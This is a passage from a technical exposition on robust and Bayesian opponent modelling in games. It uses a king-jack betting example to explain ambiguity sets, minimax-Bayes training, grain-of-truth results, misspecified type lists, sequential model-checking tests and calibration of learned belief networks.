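In a single hand, the payoff against a belief equals the payoff against its mean, so only the means of the beliefs in an ambiguity set matter. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for planning when the chances of moving between states are uncertain. In the king-jack game, every ambiguity set reduces to a range for the mean of q, and the choice of distance determines its width. The player compares this range with 5/6.

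The example above uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two beliefs' probabilities. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can move 0.05 of probability from the types she does well against to the type she does worst against. Some researchers use the L1 distance, which leaves out the half, so their radius of 0.1 is the same as 0.05 here.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the adversary's belief q from the posterior p is Σ_t q(t) log(q(t)/p(t)). It measures changes relative to the posterior, so the same radius allows less movement when she is nearly certain. With a radius of 0.0094, the adversary can lower the probability of the bluffing type from 0.857 to 0.807, but if it starts at 0.99, he can lower it only to 0.974. He cannot assign positive probability to a type whose posterior probability is zero, because the divergence would be infinite.

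The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how different the types are. Turning one belief into another means moving probability between types, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of each amount moved times the distance between the two types. Suppose the types bluff with none, 80% or all of their jacks, and the distance between two types is the difference in q. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can move 0.25 of probability from the constant bluffer to the 80% bluffer, but only 0.05 to the honest type. Either way, the mean of q falls by 0.05.

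The difference between the last two distances matters most when the player has wrongly ruled something out. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) compares them in an example where an agent's prediction gives a rare catastrophe no probability. The KL worst case was barely lower than the ordinary estimate, while the Wasserstein worst case was -345, about a hundred times worse. KL therefore protects the agent less as it becomes more confident. But the Wasserstein distance requires the player to decide how far apart any two types are, and her protection depends on that choice.

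### The radius is also a guess

A player who doubts her probabilities has little reason to trust a radius she has made up. If the radius is too large, it can cost her most of what she could gain from knowing her opponent. In the king-jack game, with a radius above 1/6, the low end of the range stays below 5/6 even when she is certain he is a bluffer, so she never starts calling every big bet, however many she sees. Against a constant bluffer, she eventually loses 0.75 per hand when she could break even, which gives up the entire gain. A radius of 0.05 changes at most one hand, so it costs her only about $0.08 per match on average but offers little protection.

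One reply is to work out the range from the doubt that made her want protection. Suppose she would accept any prior for the bluffing type between 0.5 and 0.7. She can update both ends by Bayes' rule:

| Big bets seen | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Robust response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | Folds |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.824 | Folds |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.903 | Calls a quarter |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.949 | Calls all |

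She goes through the same three stages, but the range now shrinks as evidence accumulates. After ten big bets, it is less than 0.001 wide. This shrinking is appropriate if only the prior is in doubt. But if her descriptions of the types are wrong, every update repeats the error, and the range can shrink around the wrong answer.

She can also test several radii against opponents she already knows. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) did this with a simulated racing car. It used self-play to build a varied set of ten opponents, and the car kept a belief over the ten. The car chose its path by the worst expected cost across a set of beliefs within a chi-squared distance of its own. Like a set defined by KL divergence, this set contains no belief that gives probability to a type whose current probability is zero.

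The table gives the share of 400 races the car won at each radius, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers divided the radius by eight, the number of opponents the car sampled from its belief at each step:

| Scaled radius | Wins without updating | Wins with updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.025 | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.4 | 50.3% | 57.3% |
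| 0.75 | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 49.8% | 59.0% |

Without updating, the larger radii lowered the car's performance by up to ten percentage points, but with updating they lowered it by almost nothing. At the largest radius, the worst case could put all the weight on any one of the eight sampled opponents. As the car recognised its rival, more of the eight were copies of the same opponent. This left fewer distinct possibilities for the worst case, so the protection faded even though the radius stayed the same.

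A larger radius also made the car drive more cautiously. The share of readings in which it was less than half a second from a collision fell from 7.9% at the smallest radius to 4.8% at a radius of 0.2, and was between 5.4% and 5.8% at the larger radii. But Sinha and colleagues measured this in races where the car did not update its belief about its opponent, so the results do not show how much of the extra safety remained once the car had identified its opponent and begun to drive more aggressively.

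### Training against the least favourable prior

A player with no information about her opponents can avoid choosing a radius by preparing for every possible prior. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used this approach, called minimax-Bayes, to train agents that must cooperate with unknown partners. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

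max over π of [min over β of U(π, β)],

where β is a prior over the training partners and U is the agent's expected payoff. During training, the policy improves against the current prior while the prior shifts towards the partners with whom the agent does worst.

The prior at the solution is called the least favourable prior because it leaves even the best-prepared player with the lowest expected payoff. In the king-jack game, it gives the bluffing type a probability of 5/6. The three stages arise because the least favourable belief in any range is the one closest to 5/6.

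Villin and colleagues point out that knowing the least favourable prior is not enough to find the robust policy. Calling everything is also a best response to the least favourable prior, 5/6, but only c = 1/4 guarantees -0.75 against every other prior.

Villin and colleagues first tested the method in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could calculate everything exactly. Each round pays both players 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and his partner gets nothing. The agent trained with nine partners, such as one that always defects and one that cooperates until its partner defects. The researchers then tested it with 512 new partners whose play was close to that of the originals:

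| Trained to improve | Average, training partners | Worst, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 7.96 | 2.78 |
| Average under a uniform prior | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 | 2.48 |

With the training partners, the agent trained for the worst case scored 0.85 points lower on average but one point higher with its worst partner. With the new partners, it did better on both measures.

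This training also kept the agent from learning how to respond to cooperative partners. The least favourable prior put all its weight on the partner that always defects, against whom nobody can earn more than 3, so the agent got no practice with cooperative ones. With one training partner, it earned 9 points less than the best possible policy would have.

Training on regret reduces this problem. Regret is the difference between what a player earns against a type and the most she could have earned against it. A partner that makes every policy do badly causes little regret, so it no longer dominates training. The agent trained on regret fell at most 3.79 points short with any training partner. In the king-jack game, the regret from calling a fraction c of big bets is 1 - c against the bluffing type and 5c against the honest type. The two are equal at c = 1/6, so a player minimises her largest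 regret by calling a sixth of big bets, slightly fewer than the equilibrium strategy calls.

Villin and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a cooking game in which two chefs deliver soup together. The networks trained with ten partners and were tested with ten new ones. With the new partners, networks trained for the worst case had an average score of 196 and a worst score of 66, while those trained under a uniform prior had an average of 151 and a worst score of 34.

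These gains are harder to interpret because the network trained for the worst case also scored a higher average with the training partners, 267 to 210, even though the other network was trained to maximise that average. The other network must have been far from its best possible policy. The researchers suggest that the shifting prior works like a curriculum and speeds up learning, so part of the advantage may come from better training rather than from a more robust goal.

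### Between a small ball and every belief

Aggarwal and How object that a ball around the belief covers only small errors, while preparing for every belief ignores what the player knows. In one of their examples, a team searches for a hidden flag and gives three locations probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the defenders change their habits, the true probabilities might become 0, 0.05 and 0.95. A ball large enough to include that change would also include almost every other belief.

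They propose a different set, in which types that are rare under the original belief must stay rare but probability can move freely among the others. The player then minimises her worst expected regret over this set.

They illustrate the idea with a constructed game that has five actions and three types, with probabilities 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The Bayesian player always chooses the best action against the second type. The distributionally robust player, with an L1 radius of 0.5, mixes two all-round actions. This radius lets the third type's probability rise from 0.05 to 0.30, whereas Aggarwal and How's set caps it at 0.15. With their set, the player mixes one of the all-round actions with the best action against the first type.

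For beliefs drawn at random from the set, the player using the regret-based response earned 0.735 on average, while a player who maximised her worst payoff over the same set earned 0.696. But the regret-based player's lowest expected payoff in the set was 0.435, compared with 0.627 for the other player, so the regret-based response is a poor choice for someone who must avoid a low payoff. The Bayesian and ball responses did better when the true probabilities were close to the original belief. The new set also still involves guesswork, since the player has to choose the cap on rare types.

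### When every player guards against error

In all these examples, one player prepares for errors while her opponent's types stay fixed. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust game theory*, study games in which every player takes precautions. They drop Harsanyi's assumption that players share a known probability distribution over types. Each player knows only which payoffs are possible and prepares for the worst of them. They prove that such a game has an equilibrium if it is finite and the set of possible payoffs is bounded. However, an ex post equilibrium, in which nobody would want to change strategy after learning the true payoffs, may not exist.

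Aghassi and Bertsimas use no probabilities over the payoffs, so their players have no belief to update. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine Bayesian updating with worst-case planning for a single decision maker. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium and Its Application* (2024) does the same for games. Each player uses samples of an unknown quantity to update a posterior over that quantity's distribution.

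Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, put the ambiguity set around the other players' equilibrium behaviour instead of around a posterior. In their example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed while the family waits, which is disastrous if they step out. If both sides prepare for the worst, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. With an ambiguity set of suitable radius, the car slows down and the family waits. They chose the Wasserstein distance because a KL set would exclude any action that the equilibrium never uses, such as stepping into the road. They prove that finding a strategically robust equilibrium is no harder, in computational complexity, than finding a Nash equilibrium.

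### Why the set cannot cover an unlisted type

The mean of any belief over the listed types is an average of their strategies, so if the opponent's strategy is not such an average, no radius is large enough to include it in the set. Before any play, the robust king-jack player folds to big bets and calculates a worst case of -0.48 per hand. But against an opponent who bets small with kings and big with jacks, she would average -1.50 per hand.

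Guarding against every belief over the listed types doesn't solve this. Suppose she lists only the honest type and a type that bluffs with half his jacks. Folding to big bets is best against both, and her worst case over all beliefs is -0.25, but she would get -1 against a constant bluffer. With the original list, guarding against every belief does lead her to the equilibrium strategy, but only because the opponent's equilibrium strategy happens to be an average of the bluffing and honest types.

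Villin and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for new partners. If each new partner is within a distance ε of a training partner, the worst-case payoff falls by less than ε × T² × R/2, where T is the number of rounds and R is the largest payoff in a round. In their Prisoner's Dilemma test, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and R was 5, so the limit on the loss was 11.25 points. The agent's worst-case payoff in training was 3, so this limit was too large to guarantee any payoff. In the test, however, the agent earned at least 3 with every new partner.

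A robust response can still help against an unlisted opponent. Sinha and colleagues raced their car against two hand-built rivals that were not on its list, 180 times per rival at each setting. With updating, going from the smallest radius to the largest raised the car's win rate from 68% to 72% against one rival and from 59% to 74% against the other. Only the second increase is clearly larger than chance. The researchers suggest that staying uncertain helped the car plan better for surprising moves, but they tested this idea on only two unlisted opponents.

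## When the true opponent is not among the types

A robust response can reduce the damage an unlisted opponent does, but it gives the player no sign that he is unlisted. She keeps applying Bayes' rule to her list, and her belief can narrow even though every type on the list is wrong. Ganzfried and Sun point out that a model can fail even against an opponent who never changes his strategy, because that strategy may not fit the player's prior or her assumption about how his play produces what she sees. Statisticians call this mismatch misspecification.

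### What a grain of truth guarantees

Suppose the player's prior assigns probability λ to the opponent's true strategy. The probability she assigns to any sequence of hands is a weighted average over her types, so it is at least λ times the true probability of that sequence. This limits how wrong her predictions can be over a whole match.

Let P(o) be the true probability of seeing o in the next hand, and M(o) the probability she gives it. The KL divergence between the two,

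D(P, M) = Σ_o P(o) log(P(o)/M(o)),

is zero when her prediction is exact and positive otherwise. The expected divergences, added up over the match, can't exceed log(1/λ). If λ is 1%, the limit is 4.6, however many hands they play. An error that never shrank would eventually break the limit, so her predictions must become accurate.

Game theorists say that such a prior contains a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 what follows when every player has one. Their result, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate it, has four premises:

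- The players repeat the same game forever and see each other's actions after every round.
- Each player knows their own payoffs and plays a best response to their own beliefs, counting future rounds at a discount.
- Each player's beliefs treat the other players' strategies as independent.
- Any event that has a positive probability under the true strategies also has a positive probability under each player's beliefs. A grain of truth is enough for this.

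Under the theorem, each player's predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the truth. With probability one, from some point on, the players also play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. This is an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, so it may include cooperation that a single round would not support. The theorem sets no limit on how long the players take to reach this point.

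Wyeth and colleagues describe a simple case in which the premises hold. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round t, or until someone else defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the values of t, the best response is a strategy of the same kind, perhaps one that defects a round before the other player probably will. The strategies each player considers possible therefore include the one the other actually uses.

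The guarantee for HBA, the method that plans against a list of types, comes from the same theorem. Albrecht and colleagues extended it to games with changing states by treating the environment as another player whose actions are the state changes.

### Why players who learn about each other may lack one

In principle, an opponent with a fixed strategy is easy to include in a list of types. An opponent who is also learning is harder to include, because he and the player face Harsanyi's regress of beliefs about beliefs. Each player's list must contain the best response to the other player's list.

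Matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose neither player ever randomises and both have learned to predict the other perfectly. If each played a best response, both would win, which is impossible. So at least one is either predicting wrongly or not playing a best response.

Nachbar turned this into a general result in papers of 1997 and 2005. It covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who commits to an action first can guarantee less than one who sees the opponent's action before replying. Wyeth and colleagues list four properties that no set of strategies can then have at once:

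- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set contains one that doesn't, and that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has an approximate best response within the set.

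Foster and Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a different argument. They add a small random amount from a continuous distribution to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected value, and the random amounts make the probability of this zero. Neither player randomises, so the contradiction above arises again. With probability one, the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

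Both results concern players who choose best responses to their beliefs about one another. They do not rule out a player learning the habits of an opponent who ignores her.

### A set of strategies that includes its own best responses

For more than twenty years, researchers knew only small sets of strategies with a grain of truth. The obvious large candidate is the set of all strategies a program can carry out, but a program that predicts its opponent by running the opponent's program never finishes if the opponent does the same.

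*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) addresses this problem by giving every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A player can ask whether a given program will take a certain action with a probability above p. The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p.

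That exception prevents the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle to find out which of two actions the program is more likely to take, and then takes the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers at random, the program takes each action half the time, so neither is more likely and the answer breaks no rule.

The strategies that programs can carry out with this help include every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the whole set. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that a Bayesian agent with a prior over this set has a grain of truth even when it faces other Bayesian agents of equal power.

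Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, and supplied the proof. If all players know the repeated game and hold these beliefs, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they do not know the game, a Bayesian player may consider exploration too dangerous and never learn enough. The players then need a form of Thompson sampling in which each player draws one hypothesis, follows the best plan for it over a long stretch, and draws again. With this method, the probability that each player's strategy is an approximate best response approaches one.

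These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the new set lacks the purity property. Some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's argument also fails, because the set is too small to allow payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle's random answers can make two actions exactly equal in value.

The result's main weakness is that all players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. The result shows that consistent beliefs can exist, but it doesn't give a player with two hundred hands to play a list of types she could use.

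### What Bayes' rule does when every type is wrong

Without a grain of truth, Bayes' rule still compares the listed types with each other. Let P be the true distribution of what the player sees in a hand, and let P_s and P_t be the distributions under types s and t. Each hand adds log(P_s(o)/P_t(o)) to the logarithm of the odds of s against t. If the opponent's strategy is fixed and her replies don't affect what she sees, the average addition is

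Σ_o P(o) log(P_s(o)/P_t(o)) = D(P, P_t) - D(P, P_s).

The odds therefore shift in the long run towards the type with the smaller divergence. Unless two types tie for closest, the posterior eventually puts nearly all its weight on the closest type, even if that type is very different from the true opponent.

Suppose the king-jack player lists two types, q = 0.02 and q = 0.98, and gives them equal probability. The opponent really bluffs with 75% of his jacks. She never sees his card, and all three strategies bet big with every king, so they differ only in how often they produce a big bet:

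| Strategy | Chance of a big bet | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Listed type, q = 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Listed type, q = 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| True opponent, q = 0.75 | 0.875 | 0 |

The type with q = 0.98 is closer to the true opponent, so she eventually becomes certain of it and calls every big bet. Against the true opponent, calling loses $0.50 per hand compared with folding. Before she saw any hands, her belief had a mean of 0.5 and she folded, so she would have done better if she had never updated her belief.

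The belief does not move steadily. Each big bet multiplies the odds of the 0.98 type by 1.94, and each small bet divides them by 49, so a few small bets more or less can reverse the result. After 80 hands, the possibilities are:

| Belief | Chance | Reply to a big bet |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99% sure that q = 0.98 | 58% | Calls |
| Less sure than that of either type | 22% | Calls or folds |
| More than 99% sure that q = 0.02 | 20% | Folds |

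She is very likely to be almost certain of a wrong type, and which one it is depends on chance. By hand 1,000, the chance that she is more than 99% sure of the 0.98 type has risen to about 97%.

Suppose she has seen exactly ten small bets in the 80 hands, the average number for this opponent. Her probability for the 0.98 type is then 99.95%. But that type makes a small bet only once in a hundred hands, and the chance that it would make ten or more in 80 is less than one in a hundred million. Her belief is so narrow because the same hands are even less likely under the other type. A narrow posterior shows that one listed type fits the hands much better than the rest, but it is no evidence that any of them fits well. Allowing for an error of 0.05 in the probabilities, as the robust player did, would not help, because she would still call.

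The true strategy is an average of the two types, with 76% of the weight on the bluffer. A belief that stayed at 76% would have the right mean and lead her to fold. Bayes' rule moves the belief away from 76% for the same reason it moved the belief in rock-paper-scissors away from the correct average of three strategies.

Seeing the cards would make matters worse, because she would become certain sooner while the true type was still missing. Each jack behind a big bet would multiply the odds of the 0.98 type by 49, and each jack behind a small bet would divide them by 49. After eight jacks in the usual proportions, six with big bets and two with small, the odds would be more than five million to one. With hidden cards, she ends up calling wrongly against opponents who bluff with between 71% and 83% of their jacks, and visible cards widen that range to between 50% and 83%.

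### When the closest type depends on how the player responds

If the player's replies affect what she sees, they also affect which type is closest. Suppose the opponent shows his card only when she calls a big bet, and that he really bets big with 60% of his kings and 60% of his jacks. She lists two types:

| Type | Big bets with kings | Big bets with jacks | Best reply to a big bet |
|---|---|---|---|
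| A | 100% | 20% | Fold |
| B | 50% | 50% | Call |

If she folds, she sees only how often he bets big, which is 60% of the time. Type A predicts 60% and type B predicts 50%, so her belief settles on A and she keeps folding. If she calls, she sees that he holds a jack in half of his big bets. Type A predicts one in six, so her belief settles on B and she keeps calling.

Either habit can therefore produce evidence for the belief that supports it. Calling is right here, and a player who settles on folding earns $0.60 less per hand than one who calls. More hands will never correct her, because type A correctly predicts everything she sees. Game theorists have studied the same problem when all the players learn. As Albrecht and colleagues recount, Dekel and others showed in 2004 that players with different priors can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In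 a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's beliefs agree with what that player observes, but may be wrong about what would happen if the players acted differently.

### Wrong types that still lead to good play

A wrong belief does no harm if it leads to the right reply. With hidden cards and the types 0.02 and 0.98, the king-jack player eventually plays correctly against every opponent who bluffs with less than 71% or more than 83% of his jacks, even though almost none of these opponents are on her list. HBA's foraging agent also did well with four hand-written types, none of which exactly matched its partners.

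Albrecht and colleagues examined when an agent can complete a task even though the true type isn't on its list. In one example, the agent must choose the same action as a partner who alternates left, right, left, right. The agent considers two types of partner, one who always goes right and one who repeats left, right, right. Each type gives the wrong prediction in about half of all rounds, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the agent finishes the task by then whatever its prior.

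If the agent lists only a partner who starts with right and then alternates, it never completes the task. It expects right when the partner goes left, and left when the partner goes right, so in every round it chooses the action it believes will complete the task when the opposite action would have done so. Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can trap an agent in a cycle like this. How much a list gets wrong therefore doesn't determine whether the agent can complete the task.

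They also give a condition under which wrong types do no harm. It compares an agent that knows the partner's true type with one that relies on its list of types. The condition holds if the situations of the task can be sorted into groups so that both agents move from group to group with the same probabilities and the finished states form matching groups. Computer scientists call this relation a probabilistic bisimulation. Both agents then have the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps.

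Existing software can check the condition efficiently, so a designer can test a list before using it. However, the check requires the true types as input, so it can show that a short list is good enough for a known population of partners but not whether the list fits an unknown partner.

### Testing whether any type fits

During a match, the player needs a test that compares her predictions with the opponent's actions instead of comparing the types with each other. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, first presented in 2015, give one that works for any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to his next action. A whole belief counts as a single hypothesis, because she can average the types' predictions by their current probabilities. The test has four steps:

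1. After each of his actions, she draws an imaginary action from the hypothesis for the same situation. This gives her a simulated record as long as the real one.
2. She scores both records. One score compares the probability of each action taken with that of the most likely action. Another measures how far the frequencies of his actions overlap with the average predicted frequencies.
3. She takes the difference between the real and simulated scores, averaged over the match so far. She then simulates more records, typically 50, to learn how large that difference usually is when the hypothesis is true.
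4. She fits a curve to the simulated differences and rejects the hypothesis if the real difference lies far from the curve's peak.

The curve can be skewed, because the differences follow a normal distribution only after many rounds. The test also allows the hypothesis to change its predictions from round to round, so it can handle opponents who react.

Albrecht and colleagues ran the test in 1,000 simulated matches of 10,000 rounds, with a correct hypothesis in half of them. The opponents chose from 2, 10 or 20 actions with random probabilities that changed every round. With suitable scores, the test was right in nearly 100% of rounds. The frequency-based score did very badly on its own, because over a long match any two of these random opponents use each action equally often. Adding either of the other scores fixed this, though one combination took much longer to reject wrong hypotheses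 when there were many actions. Each round took less than ten milliseconds to compute.

The test was less reliable against opponents who reacted to the player's actions. It generally accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. When an opponent follows a decision tree, the player sees only the branches that her own actions lead to, so a hypothesis that is wrong only about the other branches passes. Acting at random showed her more branches and greatly improved the test, though it still missed many wrong hypotheses about opponents controlled by neural networks. The test takes little computation, but acting at random in a real match costs the player money.

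Hidden cards also limit what a player can learn from an opponent's bets. Suppose the king-jack player believes that the opponent bets big with every king and 75% of his jacks, so she folds to big bets. In fact, he bets big with 75% of his kings and every jack. Both strategies produce big bets in 87.5% of hands, so no test based only on his bets will show that her belief is wrong, even though she loses $2.25 per hand by folding instead of calling.

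### Tests that allow a look after every hand

A player who checks her model after every hand has many chances to reject it by bad luck, even if it is correct. A threshold that gives a 1% risk of a false alarm in one check gives a much higher risk over a long match. Sequential tests avoid this problem.

One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis. The player starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, her stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however often she looks. She rejects the hypothesis if her stake reaches $100.

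*Test-then-Punish* (2026) builds such a test from the frequencies of another player's actions. In the king-jack game, after b big bets and s small ones, the player can estimate the chance of a big bet as (b + 1)/(b + s + 2). After the next bet, she multiplies her stake by her estimated probability for that bet, divided by the probability under the hypothesis. She can run one test for each type on her list:

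| Big and small bets seen | Stake against q = 0.98 | Stake against q = 0.02 | Posterior probability of q = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 2 | $5.60 | $25 | 82% |
| 21 and 3 | $24 | $232 | 90% |
| 28 and 4 | $112 | $2,254 | 95% |

After 32 hands, the tests have rejected both types, while the posterior probability of one of them is still rising. The chance of wrongly rejecting the whole list is at most 1%, even with two tests, because the true type would have to fail its own test.

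A test that she can check at any time needs more evidence than one she checks only once. If she had planned a single check at hand 24, three small bets would have been enough to reject the 0.98 type, which makes three or more in 24 hands only about 0.2% of the time.

In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan apply the betting method to equilibrium play. Their test monitors a group of agents and raises an alarm when the agents' behaviour no longer fits an equilibrium. It is meant for systems whose safety depends on every agent keeping to its equilibrium strategy.

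A player who has assumed that her opponent plays an equilibrium strategy can learn from an alarm that the assumption is wrong, but not what he is doing instead. The alarm may also come late. In the king-jack equilibrium, the opponent bets big in 91.7% of hands, compared with 87.5% if he bluffs with 75% of his jacks. The frequency test above typically needs about 800 hands to detect the difference.

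### What each repair costs

Once every type has failed, the player has several ways to change her belief or her response. The table shows what each earns per hand in the long run with the types 0.02 and 0.98 and hidden cards. The last column is the case in which one of her types was right all along:

| Method | True q = 0.75 | True q = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | -0.625 | -0.09 |
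| Bayes' rule with the two types | -1.125 | -0.09 |
| Adding a catch-all type | -0.625 | -0.09 |
| Tempered updating | -1.125 | -0.09 |
| Forgetting 5% of the evidence each hand | About -0.90 | -0.09 |
| Adding probabilities instead of multiplying | -0.625 | -0.97 |
| Equilibrium strategy once both types fail | -0.75 | -0.09 |

A catch-all type is a method, listed alongside the fixed types, that learns the opponent's behaviour from scratch. Albrecht and colleagues recommend including one as a practical remedy for critical lists. If the catch-all type is guaranteed to learn the true behaviour, its predictions will eventually be more accurate than those of the wrong types, and Bayes' rule will shift the belief towards it.

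In the king-jack game, the catch-all can predict big bets with the frequency estimate from the sequential test. Its odds against a listed type are then the prior odds multiplied by the stake in the table above, so the same calculation both tests the list of types and corrects for a missing one. The catch-all's probability rises from 1% to 68% after 28 big bets and 4 small ones, and to 91% after 35 and 5. If a listed type is correct, giving the catch-all 1% at the start does her almost no harm.

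The catch-all has a bigger drawback in a larger game, where it learns as slowly as separate counts at every information set. It also relies on its own assumptions. The one here still covers only opponents who bet big with every king, so it would not help against the opponent who bets big with every jack and 75% of his kings.

In tempered updating, the player raises each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With a power of 0.1, ten hands count as one. If the bets come in their true proportions, she starts calling the 75% bluffer after about 180 hands instead of 18. This protects her for most of a short match, but it only delays the mistake, because the same type is still the closest. It also slows her down when the true opponent is on the list. She starts calling the 98% bluffer after 28 hands instead of 3, which costs her about $22.

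Forgetting gives recent hands more weight than old ones. If she discounts all earlier evidence by 5% after each hand, her belief never rests on more than about twenty hands' worth of evidence. It keeps swinging between the two types, so she calls the 75% bluffer's big bets a little over half the time instead of always. Forgetting works best when the belief is wrong because the opponent has changed, the case Bard designed his particle filter to handle. When the list never contained the right strategy, recent hands are no more informative than old ones, and a player who forgets also loses the precision she would otherwise gain over a long match.

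Albrecht and colleagues study another change to the update, for opponents who switch at random between types. Ordinary updating can fail completely for such opponents. If one type always plays A and the other always plays B, the actions of an opponent who switches between them soon rule out both types. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add the probabilities of the observed actions under each type instead of multiplying them, so no single action can eliminate a type.

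Adding probabilities gives the correct proportions in the long run if the types stop randomising and no two types choose the same action. Otherwise it is biased. Suppose the opponent always plays A, and another type on the list plays A and B equally often. The belief settles at two-thirds for the true type and one-third for the other. The king-jack player who adds probabilities has the same problem. She correctly folds against the 75% bluffer, but never becomes sure enough to call the 98% bluffer, which costs her $0.88 per hand.

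Against that kind of opponent, she does better to keep a belief about the proportions in which he mixes the types. If she assumes that he picks one of the two types afresh before every hand, his big bets will lead her to estimate that he picks the bluffer about 76% of the time, which gives the correct mean of 0.75. She needs enough hands to estimate this share, and his true strategy must still be an average of the types on her list.

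As a last resort, she can switch to a safe strategy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest doing this when the test keeps rejecting the hypothesis, and they advise against relying on a single p-value without other evidence. Against the 75% bluffer, the equilibrium strategy recovers three-quarters of what she was losing by acting on the wrong belief, and she doesn't have to work out how he plays. A false alarm against the 98% bluffer would cost her $0.66 per hand for the rest of the match, but with the sequential tests false alarms happen in at most one match in a hundred.

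## Checking the calibration of learned belief models

In a large game, a player can't list every plausible opponent or apply Bayes' rule exactly to the ones she does list. Many recent programs instead use a neural network trained to take the history of a match and output probabilities, which serve as the posterior. These probabilities aren't guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule, so the designer has to check their calibration, meaning how closely they match observed frequencies.

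### Training a network to output a posterior

The designer collects or simulates matches against many opponents. Each match provides training examples that pair a history with a target to predict. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's type, its next action, and a team's collective strategy as common targets. Another target is a hidden state, such as the opponent's cards. In a simulated match the designer knows the cards, so the network can learn to predict them without adding up every hand the opponent might hold. Researchers call this amortized inference, because most of the computation happens once, during training.

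Training usually minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what turned out to be true. Suppose the designer simulates many king-jack matches in which 60% of the opponents are bluffers and 40% are honest. Among matches that open with a big bet, 75% of the opponents are bluffers. If the network outputs r for the bluffing type after a big bet, its average loss there is

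-0.75 log r - 0.25 log(1 - r),

which is smallest at r = 0.75, the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

The same holds for any number of types. Let p(t | h) be the share of type t among training matches with history h, and m(t | h) the probability the network gives that type. The average loss after h is

-Σ_t p(t | h) log m(t | h) = -Σ_t p(t | h) log p(t | h) + D(p, m).

After a history h, the network's expected log loss is the entropy of the true posterior p over opponent types plus the KL divergence from p to the network's output. The network can't change the entropy, which measures how uncertain the type remains after h. The KL divergence is zero only when the network's output equals p. A network that minimises expected log loss after every history therefore outputs the exact posterior, with the training population as its prior.

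If the designer trains on equal numbers of bluffers and honest players instead, the network will output 2/3 after one big bet. If the designer knows the real proportions, they can correct this without retraining. Multiplying the output odds of 2 by the real prior odds of 1.5 gives odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75 again.

*Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* uses a transformer, a kind of network that reads a whole sequence at once. Its theoretical analysis finds the method equivalent to sampling opponents from a Bayesian posterior, as Thompson's response does. This equivalence is a reason to expect good beliefs, but the designer still has to test the trained network.

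### Where the output departs from the posterior

The derivation does not cover histories that never occur in training. An unfamiliar opponent can produce such histories, and the network will still output probabilities for them, often confident ones. Even after a familiar history, the correct posterior for the training population may describe a new population poorly.

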